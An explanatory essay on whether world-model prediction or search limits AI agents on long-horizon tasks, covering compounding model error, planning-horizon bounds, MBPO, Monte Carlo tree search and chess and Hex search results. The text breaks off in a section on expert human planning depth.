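# World models or planning algorithms: what limits AI on long-horizon tasks

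## The claim, and the parts of an agent that plans

A long-horizon task is one that takes many dependent steps, such as cooking dinner for eight, repairing a large computer program or driving across a country. To complete such a task, an artificial agent has to predict the results of its actions and search for a course of action that achieves its goal. Its world model makes the predictions, and its planner uses them to search and then choose what to do. Researchers disagree about which of the two limits current systems.

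The best-known argument that prediction is the main limit comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and now at AMI Labs, wrote that the design and training of world models are arguably the main obstacles to real progress in AI over the next decades. He proposed a hierarchical world model, a set of models at different time scales in which the coarser ones predict the outcomes of longer stretches of action. The coarser models can predict further ahead because they leave out detail. A driver, for example, can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from what their hands and feet are doing, but not over the next half hour, because that path depends on traffic lights and other people. The driver can still predict the arrival time fairly accurately.

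The claim is that the world model is the main limit on long-horizon competence, that hierarchy is the main thing it lacks, and that search is the lesser problem. LeCun does not go quite that far in his paper. He lists existing search methods and says that in principle any of them will do. But he also calls hierarchical planning a difficult topic with few solutions, and he points out that in an uncertain world the number of imagined futures can grow as $k^t$, where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes of each step and $t$ is the number of steps, so a planner has to prune.

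Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) similarly argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that world models make distant goals tractable by changing the unit of planning from single actions to larger commitments. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) criticizes several schools of world-model research and proposes a generative design built on a language model. LeCun would reject that design, but it too is hierarchical.

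### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually write such problems down as a Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that combine planning with learning, give the standard terms. At each time step the agent observes a state (for a driver on the way to a railway station: the car's position and speed, the traffic, the minutes left) and picks an action (a turn of the wheel, pressure on a pedal). The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high for outcomes the designer wants. The agent tries to maximise its expected return,

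$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting bites hard over long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. A driver who makes ten small corrections a second gets through 1,000 steps in under two minutes, so at that time scale and that discount, catching the train hardly registers.

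A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. A value function estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state. In the common version that also takes an action as input, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

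Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy picks there. The equation lets the agent imagine only a few steps ahead and use the estimated value of the state it reaches in place of everything that comes later.

Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. A driver who takes the wrong exit has to carry on from there, but a planner that only imagines taking it can go back and try the other one. In their sense, planning produces a local solution, which applies to states near the current one and which the agent then discards. Learning produces a global solution, a policy or value function that covers every state. Many systems use both. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, plans over the known rules of the game using a learned policy and value function.

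### One cycle of model predictive control

A common way to combine these parts is model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short way ahead, executes the first part of the plan, then plans again. Control engineers have used versions of it for decades. LeCun divides the cycle into seven steps. A driver who has to move right for an exit with a truck alongside goes through something like all seven.

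1. The driver takes in the current state: speed, the position of the truck, the distance to the exit.
2. A first candidate plan comes up: speed up, pass the truck, move over.
3. The world model predicts the next several seconds under that plan. The car clears the truck just as the exit goes by.
4. The planning objective, the score by which a planner ranks imagined futures, comes out poor, because the car has missed the exit.
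5. The planner changes the plan and repeats the prediction and the scoring until it finds nothing better. Dropping back behind the truck scores well.
6. The driver carries out only the start of this plan and eases off the accelerator.
7. The states and their scores go into memory, where they can later train the value function (LeCun calls it the critic).

Half a second later the driver looks again. Perhaps the truck has slowed down too, and the old plan no longer works, but the driver had committed to very little of it. Model predictive control can work with a mediocre world model for the same reason, since new observations keep correcting its errors. But *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning can still fail when a learned world model's predictions are wrong, especially in conditions that differ from training. Its system therefore keeps adjusting the model inside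 the control loop.

The planner in the example imagines perhaps ten seconds of a forty-minute drive. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it takes to complete. The planning horizon, how many steps ahead the planner imagines, can be far shorter. The planner then needs some other signal that this exit matters. A good value function could provide it by rating the right-hand lane higher than the left. A coarser world model could also provide it, by working out a route and setting a subgoal, an intermediate state for the low level to reach ("in the right lane before the exit"). LeCun's hierarchical architecture uses subgoals, though it keeps a critic as well.

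### Rival answers

The opposing claim is that search is the limit. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in settings where the consequences of each action and a score for it were available from the start. Agents that took the best-looking next step still failed as tasks grew longer, and agents that looked ahead did better. Missing predictions cannot explain that failure, since the agents had correct ones. But the lookahead used the true consequences of actions, so the result shows how much search helps an agent with a perfect world model, which most agents don't have. Researchers who work with learned world models are also still improving search. For example, Mila, a research institute in Quebec, lists a planner called GRASP that optimises the intermediate states of a plan, so that it can work on all the steps in parallel instead of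 rolling the model forward one step at a time.

Another answer is that neither the world model nor the planning algorithm fails first. The driver may have predicted and searched well but scored the futures badly, forgotten which exit to take, or fumbled the lane change. Chen and colleagues argue that no single component decides whether a language-model agent succeeds at a long task. They say the limit is often the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps, because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Their evidence is a map of 1,547 papers that a single annotator sorted, largely by rule. It is a good guide to what researchers report but a weak basis for ranking the causes.

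The last rival view is that explicit planning may not matter much, because a learned policy may already have the necessary competence. LeCun's own 2022 paper describes how an agent can plan slowly and carefully, train a policy to reproduce the resulting actions, and from then on act without planning. He offers this as a way to acquire skills, but does not establish how much long-horizon behaviour a policy could learn this way. Wang and colleagues object that such a policy does its planning in advance and so cannot revise an early decision during the task.

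LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, is blunter than the 2022 paper. He argues that language-model agents map states straight to actions and cannot imagine the effects. He advises colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted. This seems too stark. A language model that writes out its reasoning can describe, well or badly, what an action would do before taking it. Chen and colleagues also cite measurements showing that the length of task frontier models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, without the separate world model that LeCun asks for. How far those measurements apply to messy real work is disputed, but they are evidence against the idea that long tasks must wait for a new kind of world model. A better one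 might still help a great deal.

### What would make one part the bottleneck

The natural way to test arguments of this kind is an oracle test, in which an experimenter replaces one part of an agent with a perfect or hand-made substitute, leaves the rest alone, and measures how much performance rises. If replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator raises success from 20% to 90%, prediction was the bottleneck, but if success rises only to 22%, the main problem is in another part of the agent. Wang and colleagues ran a small test like this on a single decision. When they forced a correct first action, their different planning strategies performed equally well afterwards, which shows that the gap between the strategies came from the first action.

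The test measures how much a part limits the agent's performance now, but not how hard the part is to improve. LeCun's phrase about obstacles to progress covers both. A part could have a large oracle gain and be easy to fix, in which case it limits today's agents without being much of an obstacle to research.

A harder problem is that parts interact. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an experimenter has two world models and two search procedures and tries every combination:

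| | Ordinary search | Better search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 20% success | 30% success |
| Better world model | 30% success | 80% success |

Starting from the ordinary agent, upgrading either the world model or the search alone adds 10 points, but upgrading both adds 60 rather than the 20 that simple addition would give. A laboratory that tried the upgrades one at a time would conclude that neither part matters much and look for the fault in memory or execution. A laboratory that already had the better search would find that the better world model adds 50 points and call it the bottleneck. One that already had the better world model would find the same about search. Both would have measured correctly for the agent they tested, so whether the world model is the limit always depends on the agent's other parts.

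A weak planner may never find the right plan, even with an excellent world model. When the world model is faulty, a strong planner runs into model exploitation, where it tries so many plans that it finds the ones that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats this as the main way long-horizon planning fails, because a planner that optimises inside a learned model is in effect searching for that model's errors.

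### Where the model ends and the planner begins

Hierarchy causes a further difficulty because it changes both the world model and the planner at once. Suppose a delivery robot needs 60 steps to cross a building and can move in four directions at each step. A flat planner, which works at a single time scale over primitive actions, faces $4^{60}$ possible sequences, about $10^{36}$, and has to chain 60 predictions to evaluate any one of them. Suppose the robot also has a coarse world model that predicts the outcome of going to a particular door. If the trip takes six such moves, with five doors to choose from each time, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences, and each needs six predictions. The chain of predictions is a tenth as long, which leaves less room for error to build up, and the search is now trivial. If the robot then reaches its goal, we can't tell from that success alone whether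 it needed better prediction or easier search.

The gains from temporal abstraction, the treatment of many actions as one unit, are usually credited to the world model. Moerland and colleagues classify it as part of model learning because an abstract action carries the agent from the present state to a state $n$ steps later. A researcher who works on search could fairly reply that the planner improved because it had fewer sequences to compare. One way to test these explanations is to give a flat planner a perfect one-step simulator. This removes prediction error but leaves the search problem unchanged, so any further gain from adding hierarchy must come through the search or the scoring. The Shanghai team point out that hierarchy reduces the search only if the agent can carry out each commitment; a plan to go through six doors fails if the third is locked.

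The same ambiguity can arise in arguments about human work. In the comments under *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, a post about an early language model on the forum LessWrong, two people discussed what an automated designer of neural networks would need. One said that human researchers form abstract theories of why some approaches work, run experiments to test the theories, and repeat. This commenter concluded that finding good hypotheses and efficient tests is a planning problem. The other replied that such a researcher looks about one step ahead, and that the important missing piece is the ability to generate the theories.

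Up to that point they agree on what researchers do and differ over which part of the mind to credit. But the second commenter also made a testable claim, that planning many experiments ahead wastes effort on refining theories about data nobody has gathered, and that the effort would be better spent gathering some. An oracle test could check this by giving a research system good candidate theories and measuring whether looking beyond the next experiment improves its results.

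## Prediction: how model error limits how far ahead a plan can go

Most world models take a state and an action and predict the next state. Moerland and colleagues call this kind of model a forward model. To look further ahead, a planner feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next planned action, and repeats this for as many steps as it needs. The resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout.

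Only the first state in a rollout comes from the real world. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section is about to drive down a corridor. Its world model starts from the robot's true position, but its prediction for the first move is a centimetre too far to the left. The model predicts the second move from that wrong position and adds another error. Forty moves later, it predicts that the robot will pass through a doorway when the real robot would hit the frame.

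### How fast the errors add up

The simplest calculation assumes that each prediction is either right or wrong, that errors are independent, and that a rollout never recovers from a wrong state. A model that predicts 99% of steps correctly then gets a whole 100-step rollout right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of an error-free rollout at 69 steps, and a 99.9% model has the same chance at 693. On these assumptions, cutting the one-step error rate by a factor of ten makes the usable rollout about ten times longer.

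A model's errors can grow faster than they would at a constant error rate per step. A learned model is most accurate on states like those in its training data, and a slightly wrong rollout may reach states that never occur, such as a robot halfway inside a wall. If accuracy is 99% for the first 20 steps and then drops to 95%, the chance of a correct 100-step rollout falls from 37% to about 1%. Some physical systems also amplify small differences. For example, a billiard ball that starts a millimetre off line can hit the third cushion a hand's width from its target. A planner makes these errors worse through model exploitation, which means choosing the plans that the model is most wrong about.

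Errors can also grow more slowly, or shrink. A robot that drives along a wall until it meets the corner ends up in the corner even if the model had its starting position wrong by a few centimetres. Many errors involve details that no plan depends on, such as the pattern on the carpet. Under model predictive control, errors build up only until the next observation.

### From wrong states to wrong values

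A planner cares about predicted states because it needs to know how much reward a course of action will bring. The standard result on how model error affects that estimate is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1:

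$$\left|V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^\pi_s$ is the true value of starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$, $\hat V^\pi_s$ is the corresponding value in the model, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the model's largest error in the expected reward of any single step. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in a step, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$ means that it misplaces at most 1% at each step.

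The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The effect of reward errors on the predicted total grows in proportion to this horizon, because each step adds another small error. The effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon. A single wrong transition can put the imagined agent in a state where all the remaining rewards are wrong, which can throw off the total by up to one effective horizon's worth of reward. The number of steps at which this can happen is also about equal to the effective horizon.

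The square overstates the damage once errors become common. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% at every step without end, until it has misplaced more probability than exists. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and the predicted distributions still overlap. At least $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ remains, which is the same 99%-per-step arithmetic as above. Their bound on the value error is never larger than the lemma's, and they construct a case that reaches it exactly. With perfect reward predictions and 1% of probability misplaced per step, the two bounds work out like this:

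| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma: error up to | Lobel and Parr: error up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error in a value estimate can grow with the square of the effective horizon while the model averages much less than one error over that horizon. Beyond that, the error levels off because it can't exceed the largest possible value. At an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, a model that puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states at each step can misestimate value by 91% of the largest possible value.

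In the worst case that Lobel and Parr construct, an agent stays forever in a room where it receives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a room with no reward and no exit. This kind of transition error has the same effect as heavier discounting, because the model undervalues rewards far in the future.

Both bounds compare how a single policy performs in the world and in the model. A planner that uses the model to choose its policy can lose up to twice as much, because it may overestimate the policy it picks and underestimate the best one. These are worst cases, and a model can assign 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes at every step and still rank the best policy first. The lemma proves that small errors can ruin a long plan, but it doesn't show how often they do.

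### When a shorter plan is a better plan

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that when predictions get worse with distance, a planner often does better by looking less far ahead, even with unlimited computing time. They separated two discount factors that textbooks usually treat as one. The evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is part of the task and determines how much later rewards count. The planner uses its own guidance discount $\gamma$, which it can set lower to plan as if later rewards mattered less.

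Their agent estimates a model from $n$ samples of each action in each state, finds the policy that is best in that model under the guidance discount, and then has to live with the policy in the real world under the evaluation discount. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value it loses compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

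where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards and the guidance discount.

The first term accounts for the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals the difference between the two effective horizons times $R_{\max}$, and it vanishes when the planner looks as far ahead as the task requires. The second term accounts for error in a model learned from limited data, and it rises as the planner looks further ahead. Part of the rise comes from the squared horizon, as in the simulation lemma, and the rest comes from growth in $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$. A planner that ignores all future rewards has only one candidate policy, which is to take the largest immediate reward (barring ties). As the horizon lengthens, almost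 any policy could be optimal, depending on the transitions. With that many candidates and little data, some bad policy will look excellent in the model by chance, which is a form of overfitting.

As the planning horizon gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. More data shrinks the second term without changing the first, so the best horizon gets longer as the model improves. The bound is useful for showing this tradeoff, but it is far too loose to set a specific horizon. For a task with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99, and a planner with 20 samples of each action and a guidance discount of 0.9, the two terms add up to more than $170\,R_{\max}$ at 95% confidence, even though the loss can't exceed $100\,R_{\max}$.

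To test how loss varies with the guidance discount, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions. They set the evaluation discount at 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the agent learned from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions. The loss curve was U-shaped. The best guidance discount rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps.

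The gap is so large partly because the worlds are random. When there are ten states and each action can lead to five of them, the effects of a choice fade within a few steps, so looking far ahead would gain little even with a perfect model. It would gain more in a building with locked doors, where a choice can matter much later. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit of a lower discount depends strongly on the size and distribution of the data and on how quickly the effects of a choice fade. A short horizon can also help agents that learn a value function directly, with no world model. Amit and colleagues showed that for several such methods, lowering the discount is equivalent to adding an explicit regularization term, a penalty that discourages overfitting, to the training loss.

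In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator of a game in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The planner used UCT, a search procedure that samples imagined trajectories and concentrates on the promising ones. Episodes usually ran to hundreds of steps, yet the planner earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth of well under 20 steps. The best depth grew as the number of sampled trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Even with a perfect simulator, a few thousand trajectories show only part of what it would predict, and the planner overfits to that sample just as it would to a bad model. An agent that does best with a short planning horizon may therefore have an inaccurate model or too little search, and only an oracle test on each part would show which.

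Later work has mostly refined the trade-off. *POMRL* (2022) shows that prior knowledge about the transitions lengthens the best horizon, as extra data does, so an agent that has learned from many similar tasks can usefully plan further ahead in a new one. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) splits the loss into bias (systematic error) and variance (sensitivity to the particular data). To choose a horizon in practice, Jiang and colleagues had already tried cross-validation, in which the agent plans on a model built from one part of its data and checks the policy on a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed discount at every amount of data they tried.

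### Short rollouts on long tasks

An agent can also keep its rollouts short without giving up on distant rewards. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known such method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent stores the real states it has visited and uses the model to simulate a few steps from one of them under the current policy. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy and a value function on a mixture of real and simulated steps.

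A five-step rollout can start from the 900th step of a real episode, so the model doesn't have to predict the first 899. The value function connects these short rollouts into an estimate of long-term reward, using the Bellman equation from the previous section. Janner and colleagues reported that their method learned from less data than earlier model-based methods, matched the final performance of the best model-free methods, and worked at horizons where other model-based methods failed entirely. A model that was reliable for only a few steps was enough for much longer tasks, as long as the agent could learn good values and had real states to start from.

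The first analysis by Janner and colleagues implied that real data is always preferable to data generated by the model, which would make the model useless. They called this result overly pessimistic, and could justify using the model only after they added a measured estimate of how well it generalizes to new policies. Worst-case bounds on model error are a poor guide to how far ahead a particular learned model can predict accurately.

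Researchers now build on MBPO. One weakness is that it uses the same rollout length everywhere, though a model may be accurate in an open corridor and very inaccurate near a pile of boxes. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the planning horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much error accumulates around it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO more directly by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. The basic method is still in use, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it with often 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one. A more radical change is jumpy prediction, where the model predicts the outcome of many steps at once and so needs fewer successive predictions to look equally far ahead.

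### What a competent agent must know

MBPO is designed to learn a world model, but agents that learn only a policy also face the problem of prediction error if they are to be good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any such agent has an accurate world model encoded in its policy, whether or not anyone built one in.

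The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise its actions. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, if a perfect agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

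The proof is a procedure for reading probabilities off the agent's choices. Imagine a door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an experimenter who wants to learn that figure just by watching a robot choose between goals. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open at most $r$ times;
- turn right first, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open more than $r$ times.

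The robot's first turn shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. For $r = 2$, the door opens more than twice with probability 62%, so a perfect agent turns right. For $r = 3$, it opens at most three times with probability 65%, so the agent turns left. From a switch at 3, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on between 26% and 35% of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 30 and the range narrows to 29.6% to 30.6%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole one-step world model.

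An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which blurs the estimate. Writing $P$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but on goals of depth 1,000, the error is still at most 0.07.

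Rare events are the exception. If each push of the door has a one-in-a-thousand chance of locking the robot in, the bound at depth 1,000 is about 0.0015, which is larger than that chance. So an agent can meet the standard without knowing about an event that would probably happen within a thousand pushes.

Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues show that when a goal must be satisfied by the very next state, one cannot infer anything definite about the transition probabilities, even from a perfect policy. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It needs accurate probabilities when it has to choose between multi-step courses of action.

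They also tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered a model with low average error, and the error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The result is therefore less brittle than the list of assumptions suggests, although the environment was very small.

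*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the theorem still holds for agents that randomise, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and for agents that can't see the full state. It also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. In the door example, the experimenter could offer a choice between three openings in a row, which has probability 0.027, and ten failures in a row, which has probability 0.028. Because these probabilities are so close, the agent's choices between this pair and similar ones narrow the estimate of the door's chance of opening faster than the original goals do.

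Cifuentes acknowledges that the partially observed case is strange. His goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal while knowing very little about the underlying world. His proof also uses goals without deadlines, unlike most long tasks that people care about. An agent can therefore succeed by wandering at random until it reaches the goal, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

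### Necessary but not always scarce

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and take this as a reason to build explicit world models of the kind LeCun proposes. The first claim follows from their assumptions. It also supports the view that prediction matters most, because where nobody can learn how the world behaves, no planner can make an agent reliable on deep goals of this kind.

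The second half is weaker. The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so an agent that became competent through trial and error alone has already learned the necessary world model. That could equally be a reason not to build one separately. The theorem also doesn't support the case for hierarchy. The model it recovers is a flat, one-step model, and the agent needs it because the theorem requires competence at goals like "at most 30 openings in 100 pushes". A driver who can predict the arrival time but not the traffic lights would fail many such goals but still catch the train.

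The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a world model, but not that an agent with an accurate model will be competent. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that knows its environment but makes planning errors can fall short of their standard, and that their procedure might then miss what the agent knows. To show that the model is the limiting factor, one would have to improve a failing agent's model and see the agent succeed.

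Some models cannot be improved because they are already perfect. A few dozen lines of code can simulate a Rubik's Cube exactly, so a rollout has no errors even after a million turns. But the cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, so a program that only tries random turns in the simulator will practically never solve it. It also needs a way to search, or a score that shows when it is getting closer.

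## Search: what more planning computation buys

A planner with a perfect world model could in principle simulate every course of action and pick the best. If each step offers $b$ actions and the planner looks $d$ steps ahead, it has $b^d$ sequences to compare. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves on average, which gives 900 sequences for two moves, 810,000 for four and about 590 trillion for ten. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further in the same time.

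A planner that needs to look further has to reduce $b$ or $d$. It can reduce $b$ by ignoring unpromising actions, if it can recognise them. It can reduce $d$ by stopping early and applying a value function, or by using subgoals to split one long search into several short ones.

Probably no shortcut works on every planning problem. The computer scientist Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning is PSPACE-complete even when the planner knows all the rules, every action has a certain outcome and every fact about the world is either true or false. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that any general method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

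One reason is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose a row of 20 switches is all off. The rightmost can flip at any time, but any other switch can flip only when its right-hand neighbour is on and everything further right is off. Reaching the state where only the leftmost switch is on takes $2^{20}-1$ flips, more than a million, even though the rules are simple. Bylander's result shows that a perfect world model is not always enough, but it doesn't show that search limits any particular agent, because most everyday tasks are far easier than this.

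### Two ways to search selectively

Monte Carlo tree search concentrates a limited number of imagined moves on the most promising parts of the tree. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own world model. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, the planner follows actions it has already explored until it selects one it hasn't tried.
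2. The world model predicts the reward and the next state, which the planner adds to the tree.
3. The value function estimates the future reward from the new state, and a learned policy suggests which actions to try there later.
4. The planner carries this estimate back along the path and updates the average return and the visit count of every action on it.

After a set number of simulations, the agent picks an action in proportion to how often the search visited it, or simply the most visited one. In the first step, the planner selects the action with the highest value of a formula like this one, which AlphaZero uses:

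$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return found so far, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the learned policy assigns to the action, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that $c=1$ and that a chess program has run 100 simulations, 80 through one move and 20 through another. The first move has an average return of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.6, so it scores 0.57. The second has an average return of 0.45 and a policy probability of 0.4, but it scores 0.64 because it has had fewer simulations, so the program tries it next.

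A robot arm has no list of moves to branch on, since it can turn each joint by any amount. Planners for such tasks often use the cross-entropy method. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, run it as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped probability distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and score the result by its distance from the goal.
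3. Keep the best 30 sequences, and refit the distribution to them.
4. Repeat from step 1 until there have been 30 rounds, then execute the mean of the final distribution.

This takes 9,000 rollouts per plan. If none of the early samples comes close to a solution, the method narrows in on the best of them anyway.

Gao and colleagues prove a limit on any planner that learns about plans only by scoring them. Suppose a plan consists of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1 and works only if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a randomly placed target. The score is always correct but reveals only success or failure. After $n$ tries and a final answer, the chance that any of them has hit the target is at most

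$$(n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. With 9,000 tries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a plan made of two numbers poses no difficulty. For ten numbers, the chance is at most about two in a million. A better world model can't help, because the predictions are already perfect. A better score could, if it showed which of the failed plans came close.

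### Exact rules, from Hex to chess

Board games are good for studying search because the program knows the rules exactly. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, though the rules stayed the same.

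Jones then varied the size of the search during play from 1 to 512 positions. Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger. But a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one position. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. A search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions, though training is done only once.

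Later work supports the finding that these gains are smooth. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's data on smaller searches and used it to accurately predict the effect of larger ones. But search can't always compensate for poor guidance. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a 13×13 board, a learned policy with search beat the same policy without search in 81% to nearly 100% of games. The policy with search still lost every game, at every search budget tested, to a program that combined search with a better heuristic (a rule for judging positions).

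In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how well a program can play chess without search. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on 15.3 billion move evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

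Against other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that had produced the training data, so it would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. In the same tournament, search added more than 400 points to the ratings of programs that already judged positions well. The engine Leela Chess Zero rose from 2418 with its value network alone to 2858 with 400 simulations per move, and AlphaZero rose from 1992 to 2470.

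The transformer's skill also came from search. Stockfish had searched for the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one processor to produce the evaluations the transformer learned from. The experiment shows that much of the search can happen before the game, though it still has to be done. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) optimises its networks for playing strength rather than for copying a search engine, and gives an example where one network finds the only move that saves a draw.

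### Do experts look further ahead?

In work published in the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class chess players did not search much deeper than weaker experts or consider many more moves, but noticed good moves much sooner. Masters also remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but have almost no advantage when the pieces are placed at random, as *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) recounts. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which bring good moves to mind. In AI terms, masters have a better policy, so their search starts with better moves.

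More recent evidence supports a larger role for search. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead they planned, how often they overlooked something on the board, and how well they judged positions.

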